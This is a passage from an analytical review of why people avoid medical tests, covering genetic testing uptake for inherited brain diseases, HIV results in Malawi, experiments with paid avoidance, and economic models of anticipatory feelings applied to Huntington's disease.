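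An international survey of families found an even lower rate overall. Chenette, McCaughey and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic testing rates of individuals diagnosed with FTD and close biological relatives*, report that 61 of 492 close relatives, or 12%, had taken a gene test. But most cases are not due to a single inherited gene, so many of these relatives had no particular reason to take one. Of the 95 who knew that their family carried a gene for the disease, 47 had taken the test, almost half. Only 14 of the other 397 had taken it.

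Half is probably too high for families in general. People who fill in a survey about the disease are likely more engaged than their relatives, and some may have learned about the family gene only because they went for testing. According to *An update on genetic frontotemporal dementia*, probably 70 to 80% of people at risk decide against testing.

A North American research group recorded refusals more directly. It tested every participant's genes without disclosing the results, and anyone who wanted to know could have a separate clinical test. According to *Cortical free-water imaging in familial frontotemporal dementia*, most participants without symptoms chose not to have the clinical test. They had already agreed to a genetic test, so they were declining the result or the process of getting it.

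### Inherited Alzheimer's and motor neuron disease

Alzheimer's usually has many causes, but a few families carry a single faulty gene that brings it on early. In the Mexican state of Jalisco, where one such fault is common, symptoms begin at about 40. Reyes-Domínguez, Figuera and Brambila-Tapia (2023), in *Perceptions of Knowledge, Disease Impact and Predictive Genetic Testing in Family Members*, interviewed nine of the 28 at-risk people they invited. Five wanted a predictive test and four did not. If none of the other 19 wanted the test, only 18% of those invited did.

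But it is hard to call all of the untested people in Jalisco avoiders. Five of the nine did not know how likely they were to inherit the disease. Three said the geneticist had told them he was not prepared to do the test, because they would need psychological support.

The evidence on motor neuron disease has the same problem. The disease, of which ALS is the most common form, progressively weakens the muscles and usually kills within a few years. Between 5 and 20% of cases result from a variant in a single gene. Howard, Forrest Keenan and colleagues (2024), in *Experiences of predictive genetic testing in inherited motor neuron disease*, interviewed 24 relatives of UK patients. Nine had taken the test, 14 did not know their status, and one had learned from a parent's negative result that she had not inherited the variant.

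Of the 14 untested relatives, five came from families in which nobody had identified the gene, so doctors would not have recommended a predictive test. Two were already having genetic counselling. Only the other seven could have been avoiding an available test, and some of them thought they might test later. The researchers recruited people to hear a range of experiences, so nine out of 24 is not an estimate of uptake.

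In *Genetic testing in ALS*, a survey of clinicians, 48% said they never offered predictive tests to relatives of patients with inherited ALS. The most common reason was that no treatment was possible before symptoms began. Uptake of tests for an untreatable disease can therefore be low even if the people at risk are as curious as anyone else.

### Does avoidance fall when a disease is treatable?

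In Offer and colleagues' estimates, avoidance is lowest for diabetes, which patients can manage, and highest for two incurable brain diseases, with cancer and HIV in between. This is roughly the order one would expect if people avoid information more when a disease is less treatable. The researchers expect people's beliefs about treatment to matter, but they leave the question to future research.

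The estimates are too uncertain to show whether avoidance differs between diseases. The gap between diabetes and Huntington's is 16 percentage points, but given the error in both figures, the true gap could be anywhere from about 35 points to slightly below zero. The Alzheimer's estimate is too imprecise to help. Researchers also studied the diseases differently. Most of the diabetes studies were American survey panels or experiments, while the HIV studies observed people in countries as different as Spain, Vietnam and Tanzania. A lower figure for diabetes might therefore reflect the method rather than the disease.

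Actual choices don't follow the pattern neatly either. At least 40% of the BRCA1 families did not ask for a result that could lead to preventive surgery, which is no lower than the share of St Louis volunteers who declined a risk score for Alzheimer's. And 62% of the smokers declined information about lung cancer, although they could have responded by quitting.

Findings on family history give some support to the idea that treatability matters. In the BRCA1 study, people with more close relatives who had had breast cancer were more likely to want their result. In St Louis, 47% of people with a parent who had Alzheimer's declined theirs, compared with 33% of those without. Perhaps seeing a disease up close makes people more eager for a result they can act on and more afraid of one they can't. But the two studies took place decades apart, and many other things could explain the difference.

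The cleanest comparison keeps the people and the disease the same and changes only the treatment. In *Public attitudes toward dementia risk prediction*, 66% of 683 respondents wanted to know their risk of dementia. When the researchers asked them to suppose that an effective preventive drug existed, the share rose to 82%. The share who did not want to know fell from 8% to 2%, so most of the increase came from people who had been unsure. Both the drug and the test were hypothetical, so the real effect could be smaller. In the same survey, people who believed that a healthier lifestyle could lower their risk were no keener to know it than people who did not, so the prospect of a drug may matter more than the belief that one can lower the risk oneself.

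Motor neuron disease could provide a better test. Regulators in the United States and elsewhere have approved tofersen for patients whose disease comes from a fault in the SOD1 gene, though in February 2026 it was still awaiting approval in the UK (Howard, Bekker and colleagues, 2026, *Predictive genetic testing in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS)*). A trial is testing whether the drug can delay or prevent symptoms in carriers who are still well. Tofersen does not help families with the more common C9orf72 fault.

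If people avoid the test mainly because nothing can be done, uptake should rise more in SOD1 families than in C9orf72 families. To check this, a researcher would need to count all the relatives at risk in both groups and confirm that clinics offered the test equally often to both. The two British interview studies can't show whether this happens, because each included only two people from SOD1 families.

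## How do we know that people avoid the knowledge and not the cost?

People may skip a medical test because it is expensive, far away or easy to forget, or because they don't want to know the result. Researchers who only observe what people do can rarely tell these reasons apart. Of the studies that Offer and colleagues pooled, 87% were observational. The best evidence that people avoid the knowledge itself comes from a few experiments in which researchers removed the other obstacles.

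Some people go untested because they lack information. In *Statistics and Stories*, Adam (2025) told university students in Ghana about the rate of new HIV infections and nearby testing services, and more of them took a test. Students who took a test once they knew where to go had probably not been avoiding the result. But the facts about infection rates may also have made a test seem more useful, so the experiment doesn't show how many of them had gone untested only because they didn't know about the clinics.

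### What a refusal can prove

Suppose a woman could put a dollar value on everything that matters to her about a test. Let b be what she would gain by acting on the result, c the cost and trouble of getting it, and d how much she would dislike knowing it. She will get the result if b is greater than c + d. The standard economic account assumes that d is zero for everyone and that b is never negative.

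| What she does | Costs that could still explain it | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a free test | Travel, time, needles | c + d is at least b |
| Leaves a finished result uncollected | Travel, time, forgetting | c + d is at least b, but c is smaller |
| Refuses a free test on blood already drawn | Almost none | d is at least b |
| Gives up $10 to avoid the same test | None of these | d is at least b + 10 |

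A refusal in the third row is still weak evidence, because b and d could both be zero. A woman who doesn't care about the result may say no just to finish the conversation. Offering her $10 to take the test solves this problem, since anyone who is indifferent will take the money. If she still refuses, her dislike of knowing must outweigh the result's value to her by at least $10.

We can't tell from the money why she dislikes the information. She might fear the diagnosis or someone else seeing it, and d includes both fears.

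### HIV results in Malawi

Some studies of at-risk groups suggest that up to half of the people who take an HIV test never come back for the result, according to Medical Xpress' *Contemplation increases willingness to follow up with the doctor* (2013). An experiment in Malawi tested how much small payments and shorter journeys could change that share.

In 2004, nurses visited 3,185 people in rural Malawi and offered them a free HIV test at home, using a mouth swab. 9% refused, although they didn't have to travel or face a needle. People who accepted didn't have to learn their results, which may be why so few refused. People who thought they might be infected were no more likely to refuse than others.

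Thornton (2008), in *The Demand for, and Impact of, Learning HIV Status*, followed 2,812 of those who took the test to see whether they would collect the result. Each person drew a token from a bag to determine the value of a voucher, between nothing and three dollars, that they could cash after hearing their results. The average voucher was worth about one dollar, or a day's wage. Two to four months later, the researchers put up tents at randomly chosen places and gave out results there for about a week. The average walk to a tent was two kilometres.

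Of the people who drew a zero and got no voucher, 34% collected their results. Receiving a voucher raised the share by 43 percentage points on average, and even the smallest vouchers, worth about a tenth of a day's wage, doubled it. Each additional dollar of voucher value added about nine points. Living more than 1.5 kilometres from the tent lowered attendance by only about four points, though tents more than nine kilometres away had no visitors for several days, so the researchers moved them.

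Thornton concluded that psychological barriers to learning HIV results, "if they exist at all", are easy to overcome with small cash rewards.

### Weak avoidance or inertia?

A man who doesn't collect his result without a voucher, but does for ten cents, must be nearly indifferent. In the terms above, c + d exceeds b by less than ten cents. We can't tell from this how much of c + d is trouble and how much is dread, or even whether his dread is small. He could be terrified of the result and also badly want to protect his wife from infection, and then ten cents could be enough to change his decision.

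Dread and usefulness might cancel out almost exactly for a few people, but this is unlikely for a large share of the villagers. It is more plausible that most of them had no strong feelings about the result and needed some reason to make the trip. One woman who drew a zero said she did not go because "I knew that there was nothing for me there".

Home testing also suggests that the trip mattered. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Demand for and Impact of Learning HIV Status in Malawi* reports that rapid tests in people's homes raised take-up more than the payments did. Thornton notes that almost everyone stays for the result when rapid tests are available. But people who take a rapid test expect the result within minutes, so those who dread it may have already refused the test.

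Besides paying for the walk, the vouchers may have given people an acceptable reason to attend. A villager seen at a results tent might worry that the neighbours will suspect infection, and a voucher gives him an innocent reason to be there. In Balaka, a mostly Muslim district where women may be less free to travel, men were more likely than women to attend without a voucher, but equally likely with one. The voucher may have given these women a reason to travel that their families accepted.

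The 34% may also be too low. Drawing a zero while others win money is discouraging, and some people who drew one might have gone for their results if there had been no lottery. Thornton thought this effect was probably minimal but could not measure it, because everyone drew a token. Across African clinics, about 65% of people who took an HIV test returned for the result, but most of them had presumably gone to the clinic because they wanted a test.

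Some of the data suggest avoidance. People with HIV were about 5.5 percentage points less likely to collect their results, and 11 points less likely in Balaka, where infection was most common. They may have stayed away because they suspected they were infected, or because they were too ill to walk. If fear were the reason, people who thought they were probably infected should have stayed away more often than others. Thornton found no such difference, though she doubted that people's estimates of their own risk were reliable.

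Thornton's figures limit how common strong avoidance could have been. About 79% of people with a voucher collected their results, so 21% did not come even for a payment that averaged about $1.30. Including the people who refused the test at home, at most about 28% of those offered it could have been avoiding the result strongly enough to turn down that much money. The true share is probably much lower, because some of the 28% were ill, away, or busy with the planting season.

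### Diabetes and cancer tests in China

An experiment in ten villages near Beijing came closer to removing every cost. Li, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Information avoidance and medical screening*, worked with a local hospital and asked everyone without diabetes to come to the village office. Meng and Song (2018) describe the design in a public trial registry, under the title *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening*.

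In five villages, researchers asked 664 people to estimate their own risk of diabetes. Each person then drew an envelope that set the price of a test at nothing, 10 yuan or the hospital's usual 30 yuan. As the price rose, both low-risk and high-risk people dropped out.

The high-risk people dropped out too, which is surprising because they had the most to gain from the test. Li and colleagues explain this with models in which people already feel distress about illnesses they expect. Someone who thinks she probably has diabetes might find the result more useful than her neighbour would, but also more frightening. People at high risk may also have had less money to spare, or thought they already knew the answer. Even the free test involved a needle, so people could have refused it to avoid the needle rather than the result.

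In the other five villages, the researchers ruled out the needle as a reason to refuse a test. Nurses first took blood from all 531 participants for a free basic blood count. The researchers then offered 255 of them, chosen at random, a free diabetes test on the same blood, and offered the other 276 a free test for cancer risk. Some people declined, even though they would have received the result by text message a few days later.

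Li and colleagues conclude that some people avoid a test even when it is free and takes no effort. This is a reasonable reading, but it holds only if everyone who refused had some view about the result. A villager who feels healthy and expects no useful news may turn down a free test out of indifference. Nobody paid the villagers to accept the test, so the researchers can't tell whether someone refused out of indifference or fear.

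Refusals of the cancer test are particularly hard to interpret. The test measured carcinoembryonic antigen, a protein that doctors use mainly to monitor people who already have cancer. It misses many cancers and can give false alarms in healthy people, so a well-informed villager could sensibly have declined it. The diabetes test does not have this problem.

Meng and Song say in the registry that avoidance was greater for the more severe disease, but Li and colleagues leave this out of the summary of their published paper. We can't tell from the registry whether the researchers planned that comparison in advance, because they registered the trial in 2018, two years after the experiment ended.

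The villages probably contained more avoiders than the experiment found. Everyone in the second group had come to the village office expecting a blood test, so people who did not want medical results could have stayed at home.

### Paying to stay ignorant

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, asked students to give up money if they wanted to avoid a result. They offered 194 young adults in California tests for the herpes viruses HSV-1, the usual cause of cold sores, and HSV-2, the usual cause of recurring genital herpes. According to Claremont Graduate University (2014), where Tasoff worked, the students learned about both viruses before choosing.

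The researchers drew blood from everyone, so declining the tests didn't let anyone avoid the needle. If a student didn't want the tests, her blood was poured down the sink in front of her, Ganguly told the public broadcaster KPBS (2014). The researchers promised to keep all results confidential.

The students then chose between pairs of options. In one pair, for example, a student would earn $10 more for taking the HSV-2 test than for skipping it. In another, she would earn $10 more for skipping it. A computer picked one pair at random to count, so it was in her interest to answer each honestly.

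| | HSV-1 | HSV-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gave up $10 to get the test | 22.7% | 25.3% |
| Gave up $10 to avoid the test | 6.7% | 11.9% |

Most of the students took whichever option gave them more money. More of them paid to know than paid not to know, and only 23 of the 194 paid to avoid the HSV-2 test. But price, distance, needles, forgetfulness and indifference can't explain why those 23 refused it.

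Herpes has no cure, but a test result can still be useful. Discussing the experiment in *Testing for COVID-19*, Thunström notes that people who know they are infected can adjust their behaviour. A student with HSV-2 could take precautions with her partners, for instance, so on the standard account she should have wanted the test even without the $10.

The students who paid to avoid a test probably understood the question, judging by their other answers. Ganguly and Tasoff also asked which of the two tests the students would rather have if they had to take one. Of the 21 who had paid only to avoid tests, 13 gave up $10 to have the HSV-1 test instead of the HSV-2 test, and three did the opposite. The 54 students who had paid only to get tests leaned toward the HSV-2 test, and 19 of them gave up $10 to have it instead. Since 93% of all the students thought HSV-2 was the worse virus, the avoiders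 were mostly avoiding the result they feared more.

Overall, the 194 students in *Fantasy and Dread* were less than twice as likely to avoid the HSV-2 test as the HSV-1 test. The abstract reports that they were three times more likely, but that figure comes from the main analysis, which used only the 96 students who made their herpes choices before taking part in a separate lottery experiment. So few people refused a test that a handful of different choices could change the ratio a lot.

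The students' reasons are harder to make sense of. Afterwards, the researchers asked the avoiders whether they wanted to know if they had herpes, and 15 of the 25 who answered said yes. Perhaps they wanted to know eventually but not that day, or wanted to hear it from their own doctor. Some may have said yes because they thought it was the responsible answer. Nine of the ten who said no expected a positive result to cause needless stress or anxiety. Five of them worried that other people would find out, despite the promise of confidentiality, and four did not want to feel responsible for infecting someone.

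The $10 can't settle these last two worries. A student who refuses the test so that she won't have to tell her boyfriend is certainly avoiding the information, but she may not mind the knowledge itself. Golman and colleagues' exception for strategic ignorance could cover her case, because knowing would create an obligation she doesn't have now.

The experiment may also have made avoidance look more common than it would be in a clinic. The students had just seen graphic pictures of herpes blisters, which could have made a positive result more frightening.

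Ganguly and Tasoff repeated the lottery but not the herpes experiment, and the result is a reason for caution. In the original lottery, each student had two sealed envelopes, one with a 10% chance of containing $10 and the other with a 10% chance of containing $100. Students could pay 50 cents to open an envelope immediately, or to be made to wait until the end of the session. The timing could not change what was in the envelopes, yet 83% of the students paid to hurry or delay the news.

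In the second version, 99 students could see the banknotes and rolled the dice themselves. Only 34% paid, even though giving up as little as five cents now counted. Ganguly and Tasoff suspect that students spent less because an experimenter was close by and they wanted to seem sensible. If a change of procedure can cut the share who pay by more than half, the 12% who paid to avoid the HSV-2 test is also a rough figure. The herpes experiment shows that some people will pay to avoid a medical result, but not how many would do so elsewhere.

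### Does it matter whether the disease is treatable?

Real diseases differ in too many ways to show what treatability does on its own, so psychologists have studied how people respond to diseases they believe are treatable or untreatable, sometimes by inventing the disease. In a study by Erica Dawson, Kenneth Savitsky and David Dunning, people tended to seek tests for conditions they considered severe but treatable, and to avoid tests for those they considered severe and untreatable. HealthDay's *People Shun Help for Illnesses They View as 'Untreatable'* (2006) quotes Dawson's explanation that people who feel they have no control may go out of their way to avoid information. Pharmaceutical Business Review also stresses that perceived treatability is what matters.

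People can be wrong about whether a disease is treatable. HealthDay gives cancer and HIV as examples of diseases that people see as untreatable, though in 2006 doctors could treat many cancers and control HIV. A person might avoid a useful test because she doesn't know the disease can be treated. But she might also call a disease untreatable because it already frightens her, and then learning about the treatment might not persuade her to take the test.

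Researchers can avoid the effect of prior opinions about a disease by inventing one. Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd told volunteers in a simulated doctor's visit about a fictional condition, "TAA deficiency". They told some that a simple course of pills could treat it and others that it was untreatable. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Health Screening* reports that volunteers who had first reflected on their core values were much more likely to want to know their risk, and that treatability did not affect their decisions. So some people want to know their risk even when a disease is untreatable, and a person's state of mind when offered the test may matter as much as the prognosis.

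Thornton's survey in Malawi provides similar evidence. About a third of the villagers expected HIV treatment to become available to most people in their area within five years, but they were no more likely than the others to collect their results. Five years may have been too long to matter to them, since a treatment that wasn't available yet gave them no reason to collect their results right away.

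Making a disease more frightening did not have a consistent effect either. Ganguly and Tasoff asked 236 people when they would take a test for each of two versions of another fictional disease. On average, people rated their fear at 4.4 out of 7 for the milder version and 6.1 for the worse one. But 16% said they would avoid the test for the milder version and 15% for the worse one, and 58% would seek the test in both cases. Some people said they would put off the test for longer when the disease was worse. The answers were hypothetical, and people may find it easier to say they would take a test for a disease that doesn't exist.

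Some people even want a test they have been told can't help them. In *A bias for action in cancer screening*, researchers asked Americans whether they would want a hypothetical screening test for breast or prostate cancer that would neither lower their chance of dying from cancer nor lengthen their lives. More than half said yes. Many doubted that screening could be so useless, but disbelief did not fully explain their answers. Worry about cancer and a wish for reassurance also played a part, so fear may lead some people to take a test and others to avoid it.

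## How can refusing a free and accurate test make sense?

In the standard economic account, a future illness affects a person's well-being only once it arrives, so the fear of it does not count. To explain why people refuse tests, economists added anticipatory utility, the pleasure or distress a person feels now from what she expects to happen later. With this addition, a free and accurate test can leave her worse off, because a bad result causes distress in the years before the disease starts.

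### Feelings about risk

Caplin and Leahy (2001), in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings*, extended the standard theory of choice to include people's feelings about an outcome before they learn it. Chen (2026), in *Information Greenhouse*, which is about how doctors should talk to patients who avoid tests, restates their framework in a simple form. Let v be how well a woman can expect her life to go, given what she knows. While she waits to find out, she feels φ(v), and the shape of φ determines whether she wants news.

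Suppose a woman has a 50% risk of Huntington's, and a life without the disease is worth 1 to her and a life with it 0.25. Without a test she expects 0.625, and the function φ converts that expectation into how she feels. If φ is the square root, she feels 0.79 without the test. With it she has an even chance of feeling 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75, so she would rather not know. If φ is the square, she feels 0.39 without the test and an average of 0.53 with it, so she wants the test even if she can't act on the result. If φ is a straight line, she doesn't care either way, as in the standard account.

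The square root is a concave function, so it rises steeply at first and then flattens. If a woman's comfort follows this curve as her hope of being safe grows, a little hope comforts her a lot and extra hope adds little. A bad result would therefore take away more comfort than a good result would add. The square is convex, and a woman whose comfort follows that curve gets most of it from being nearly sure that she is safe. She resembles the many people in UK clinics who said they wanted the test to reduce uncertainty.

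Someone with concave feelings may still take a test if it is useful. If learning early that she is a carrier would let her plan better and raise the value of her life from 0.25 to 0.36, the test's average would rise from 0.75 to 0.80, and she would take it.

Caplin and Leahy also showed that these feelings can make a person's preferences inconsistent over time. A woman of 30 may prefer not to know because she has years of waiting ahead of her. At 45, with symptoms, the waiting is over and she may wish she had found out at 30 and planned differently.

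*Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) applies the same idea to doctors' visits. The patient in its model cares about both her health and her beliefs about her health in the next period, so she may avoid a doctor who could tell her something frightening. But she never avoids the doctor when her problem is small, and under certain technical conditions she never picks a bad doctor in order to learn less. The second prediction seems easier to doubt, since people do sometimes prefer a doctor who doesn't press them.

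In Chen's model, the patient correctly believes her risk is 50% and simply prefers not to learn more. That assumption is a problem when the model is applied to Huntington's disease, because many people at risk report a chance well below the true one.

### Choosing what to believe

In *Optimal Expectations* (2005), the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker modelled people as holding the beliefs that make them best off overall, even if mistaken, balancing comfort now against worse decisions later. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey applied the model to Huntington's disease in *Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (2013), using data from PHAROS, a study of at-risk adults who had not taken the genetic test.

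Their version has three periods. A woman has a chance p of carrying the expansion. In period 0 she decides whether to take the test, which costs her C in money and trouble. In period 1 she makes her plans and lives with her expectations. In period 2 she learns whether she has the disease, if she doesn't already know, and lives with the results of her plans.

She can make only two plans, and the table shows how well period 2 goes under each.

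| Her plan | If she does not carry the expansion | If she carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Live as if healthy | 1 | −Ω |
| Plan for the disease | 1 − Φ | 0 |

Ω is what she loses by living as if healthy when she is sick, for example by spending her last good years saving for a retirement she won't be well enough to enjoy. Φ is what she loses by planning for a disease she doesn't have, perhaps by retiring at 45 and running out of money. Both losses are smaller than 1, so being healthy matters more to her than planning correctly.

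The weight δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much her feelings in period 1 count compared with her life in period 2. If δ is 0, she doesn't mind expecting bad news, and the model becomes the standard one.

A woman who takes the test has to believe the result, but if she declines it, she can adopt any belief π about her chance of carrying the expansion, whatever the true probability p is. She must then act on π. If she convinces herself that she is healthy, she also plans as if she were healthy, which leaves her worse off in period 2 if she is wrong.

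A person can end up with a comforting belief by ignoring signs that contradict it, such as new clumsiness with buttons. Oster and colleagues don't claim that anyone consciously chooses an estimate of their own risk.

An untested woman who is going to live as if she were healthy is best off believing that her risk is zero. Any belief low enough for her to choose that plan leads to the same life later, and believing that the risk is zero feels best in the meantime.

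### What the test is worth

Consider that woman first. She spends period 1 looking forward to a healthy life, which is worth δ to her. Period 2 then brings 1 if she is healthy and −Ω if she is not. Her total is

δ + (1 − p) − pΩ

If she takes the test, she has a 1 − p chance of a good result. That gives her 1 in period 2 and δ in period 1, when she looks forward to it. A bad result gives her 0 in both periods, because she plans correctly for the disease but knows that it is coming. Her total is

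(1 + δ)(1 − p) − C

Subtracting the first total from the second gives the value of the test:

p(Ω − δ) − C

Each term corresponds to a part of the earlier account of refusals. pΩ is the benefit of acting on the result, pδ is the dislike of knowing, and C is the cost and trouble. The benefit and the dislike are both multiplied by p because a good result only confirms what she already believed, so the test changes her plans and mood only if the news is bad.

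Suppose δ is 0.5, Ω is 0.6 and C is 0.06. At a risk of 50%, the test is worth 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.5) − 0.06, or −0.01, and she refuses it. At 80%, it is worth 0.8 × (0.6 − 0.5) − 0.06, or 0.02, and she takes it. She takes it at the higher risk because living as if she were healthy is more likely to be a mistake, even though her preferences are the same.

Now suppose Ω is 0.4. At a risk of 50%, the test is worth −0.05 before she counts any cost, so she refuses it even if it is free. At a risk of 80%, the test is even less attractive, at −0.08. Anyone whose δ is at least as large as her Ω will never take the test, however high her risk.

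The next table compares these women with one who has no anticipatory feelings. C is 0.06 throughout, and each woman's Φ equals her Ω.

| δ | Ω | Value of the test at 50% risk | Value of the test at 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.01 (refuses) | 0.02 (takes it) |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.11 (refuses) | −0.14 (refuses) |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 (takes it) | 0.06 (takes it) |

The woman in the last row would take the test at any risk between 10% and 90%. Outside that range she is already so sure of her status that the answer isn't worth a nuisance of 0.06. The same nuisance matters little to her at a risk of 50%, but it is enough to deter the woman in the first row, because dread has already cancelled most of the benefit for her. Together, moderate dread and a modest nuisance can therefore produce a low rate of testing.

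### When untested people stop pretending

The formula above applies only while the untested woman lives as if healthy. At a high enough risk, the drawbacks of pretending become too great, and she plans for the disease without taking the test. The model has to include the risk level at which she makes this change.

She picks whichever plan suits her belief π, and planning for the disease becomes the better choice once π passes Φ/(Φ + Ω). This is one half when the two losses are equal. A woman who has decided to plan for the disease still wants to be as hopeful as that plan allows, so she sets π at this point. Her total is then

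(1 − Φ) × [δΩ/(Φ + Ω) + (1 − p)]

Setting this equal to the total for living as if healthy, δ + (1 − p) − pΩ, and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = Φ/(Φ + Ω) + δΦ(1 + Ω)/(Φ + Ω)²

When δ is 0.5 and both losses are 0.6, p* is 0.83, where both totals equal 0.167. She lives as if healthy until her risk passes 83%, whereas a woman with the same losses but no anticipatory feelings would switch at 50%.

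In an earlier working paper with the same title (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey 2011), the second term has a minus sign (1 − Ω) in one line and a plus sign in others. The minus sign would put the threshold at 0.58. At that risk, living as if healthy is worth 0.57 and planning for the disease only 0.27, so she would not be indifferent between them. The minus sign would also misclassify the woman at 80% risk, who should still be living as if healthy. The published paper has the plus sign. It contains a smaller error in the value of testing above the threshold, where δ + Ω should read δ + Φ, but the two expressions are equal when the losses are equal.

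As the woman's risk rises above 83%, the test quickly loses value. She has already made the right plan for a carrier, so a bad result would give her little useful information and would end her remaining hope. With these numbers, she takes the test when her risk is between 60% and about 85%, and refuses it when her risk is lower or higher.

### What a treatment would change

An effective early treatment would raise Ω, because a carrier who lives as if healthy would miss the treatment. If Ω rises from 0.6 to 0.9 and nothing else changes, the test is worth 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.06, or 0.14, at a risk of 50%, so the woman who refused it would now accept.

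A real treatment would probably do more than that, because it would also make a bad result easier to live with. Suppose it improves life with the disease by 0.3 for a carrier who plans for it. The loss from ignoring the disease is then 0.9, and the dread of a bad result falls from 0.5 to 0.35 because she can expect a better life with the disease. The test is worth 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.35) − 0.06, or about 0.22. Even the woman with an Ω of 0.4, who refused a free test, would now take it.

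The important word is "early". AMT-130 might hardly change Ω for a healthy carrier, since its trial included only people with symptoms.

### What the PHAROS participants believed and did

A model can explain a refusal and still be wrong about why people refuse. PHAROS provides a better check than a count of tests, because its researchers recorded what participants believed and how they lived. They saw the 1,001 participants roughly every nine months at about 40 sites in the United States and Canada. At each visit, an examiner used a neurological exam to score the participant's movement problems, then rated his or her own confidence that the person had the disease. Participants didn't learn these ratings. They estimated their own chance of carrying the expansion on a scale from 0 to 100.

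About 7% of participants whose status was uncertain took the test within ten years, and about 5% took it before they had any signs of the disease. The 104 people who eventually took it, about 10% of the total, probably include some whose symptoms had already made it clear that they had the disease. PHAROS enrolled only people who had not been tested, so it left out those who had wanted a test early. Oster and colleagues think this matters little because so few people ever take the test, but their estimate of that share, 5 to 10%, is well below the 17% in the UK.

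In the working paper, the testing rate rose with the signs of disease, from 1.5% for people with no movement problems to 4.6% for those with the most. This agrees with the part of the model in which testing rises with risk. The model has less support at low risk. The risk for a person without symptoms falls with age, from about 49% in the late twenties to about 4% in the late fifties, so the value of the test should fall too. Testing rates hardly varied with age, though with so few tests a decline would be hard to detect.

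The participants' beliefs about their risk changed little with their signs of the disease. As the chance of carrying the expansion approached 100%, their average estimate of it rose only from about 40% to just over 50%. Among people whose examiners were at least 99% confident that they had the disease, the average estimate was 52%, and 11% said they had no chance of carrying the expansion.

These estimates are less extreme than the model predicts. In the model, untested women believe their risk is zero until they reach the threshold, when their belief jumps to one half if the losses are equal. Oster and colleagues suggest that people may be drawn to 50% because it was their risk at birth. That can't be the whole explanation, since the averages hardly change when people who answered exactly 50% are excluded.

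The participants' decisions fit the model better. Oster and colleagues looked at eight life events and found that five differed between people certain they carried the expansion and people certain they didn't. The next table compares two groups with people who had learned they were not carriers. One group was certain they were carriers, and the other was untested people with the highest movement scores, whose true risk was above 90%. The figures are percentage-point differences in the chance of reporting each event in the past year.

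| Event | Certain carriers | Untested, over 90% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy, own or partner's (under 40) | +20.0 | +6.0 |
| Divorce (if married) | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Retirement | +5.8 | +3.2 |
| Major financial change | +15.8 | +1.2 |
| Change in recreation | +11.7 | +1.0 |
| All five together | +10.2 | +1.9 |

If the untested group had acted on its risk, the last figure should have been around 9 or 10 points. The estimate of 1.9 has a margin of error of nearly 5 points either way, so these people clearly didn't behave like carriers, but they may have adjusted their behavior somewhat. Retirement is an exception, because the untested group was significantly more likely to retire than non-carriers. The pregnancy figure is too imprecise to support a conclusion, since its margin of error includes both zero and the full effect for carriers.

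People with few or no signs of the disease are weaker evidence against the standard model. A woman with a 40% risk would live as if healthy in that model too, if planning for the disease by mistake and ignoring it by mistake were equally bad. People who live as if healthy at 90% risk are hard to reconcile with the model. Without anticipatory feelings, it can explain them only if planning for the disease by mistake is at least nine times as bad as ignoring it by mistake.

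Oster and colleagues doubted that the losses could be so unequal. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the same about having children. The answers were fairly evenly split. But the survey asked only which mistake people would prefer, not how much worse the other would be, so it did not test the nine-to-one ratio. People at risk of Huntington's might also answer differently.

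Neither the cost of testing nor the fear of losing health insurance explains the refusals well. The laboratory work cost $200 to $300, and perhaps twice that with the required consultations, but only 20% of participants called cost an important reason for not testing. Testing was almost as rare in Canada (7%) as in the United States (5%), although Canadians had less reason to fear losing health insurance.

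Many people who avoid the predictive test take a gene test once they know they are ill. In PHAROS, 30% of those with acknowledged symptoms had taken the test, and in COHORT, another study, 75% of previously untested people who noticed symptoms later took it. To explain this, the model must also assume that a confirmed diagnosis has some practical value, for example in a disability claim. People who already know they are ill have no comforting belief to protect, so even a small benefit can justify the test. Their doctors may also order it, in which case their choice reveals little about their feelings.

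### Could brain damage explain the optimism?

Huntington's disease damages the parts of the brain that people use to notice their own impairments. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, argue that Oster and colleagues overlooked this. Some of the PHAROS participants' optimism could be this lack of awareness, called anosognosia, which a test result doesn't cure.

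Their evidence comes partly from studies in which patients overestimated their own abilities but rated other people's accurately. So the patients understood the questions and could recognise the problems in others but not in themselves. Unawareness can also begin before diagnosis. In one study of undiagnosed carriers, most of them ten or more years from a diagnosis, those closer to diagnosis were less aware. In another, half of the carriers who developed visible symptoms during the study did not notice them at first.

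Klinowski and Paulsen also point to a pattern in PHAROS that the model can't produce. In the model, untested people should eventually stop believing they are safe as their true risk rises, so the share who report a risk of zero can only fall. In PHAROS, that share was highest among the people with the most visible symptoms. Anosognosia would explain this, because it gets worse as the disease advances.

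Oster and colleagues had considered a related objection, that mental symptoms might confuse participants. They replied that people failed to update their estimates even at fairly low movement scores, when they were unlikely to be too impaired to understand the question. They also saw no reason for confusion to make people consistently optimistic. Both points answer the objection about confusion well, but they are weaker against anosognosia, because people with anosognosia are not confused about the question and their errors do run in one direction.

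People with low movement scores are also less biased than the comparison with 50% suggests. The average participant was 42 when the study began. By the same paper's figures, a person in their early forties without symptoms has a risk of about 37%, so an estimate of 40% is about right. The working paper gives a risk of 54% for people with scores of 1 to 3, which would make them optimistic by about 14 points. People with scores above 11 had a risk of 98% and underestimated it by more than 40 points. Most of the optimism is therefore among the people in whom anosognosia is most plausible.

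Some participants may have missed symptoms that a trained examiner could see. Oster and colleagues adjusted for this by using the share of known carriers who notice their symptoms at each score. But people who know they carry the expansion may watch themselves more closely than people who don't, which would make the adjustment too small.

Anosognosia can't be the main reason healthy people refuse the test, since about half of them don't carry the expansion. So the objection weakens the evidence on beliefs and decisions among people with symptoms, but it doesn't explain why so few people get tested.

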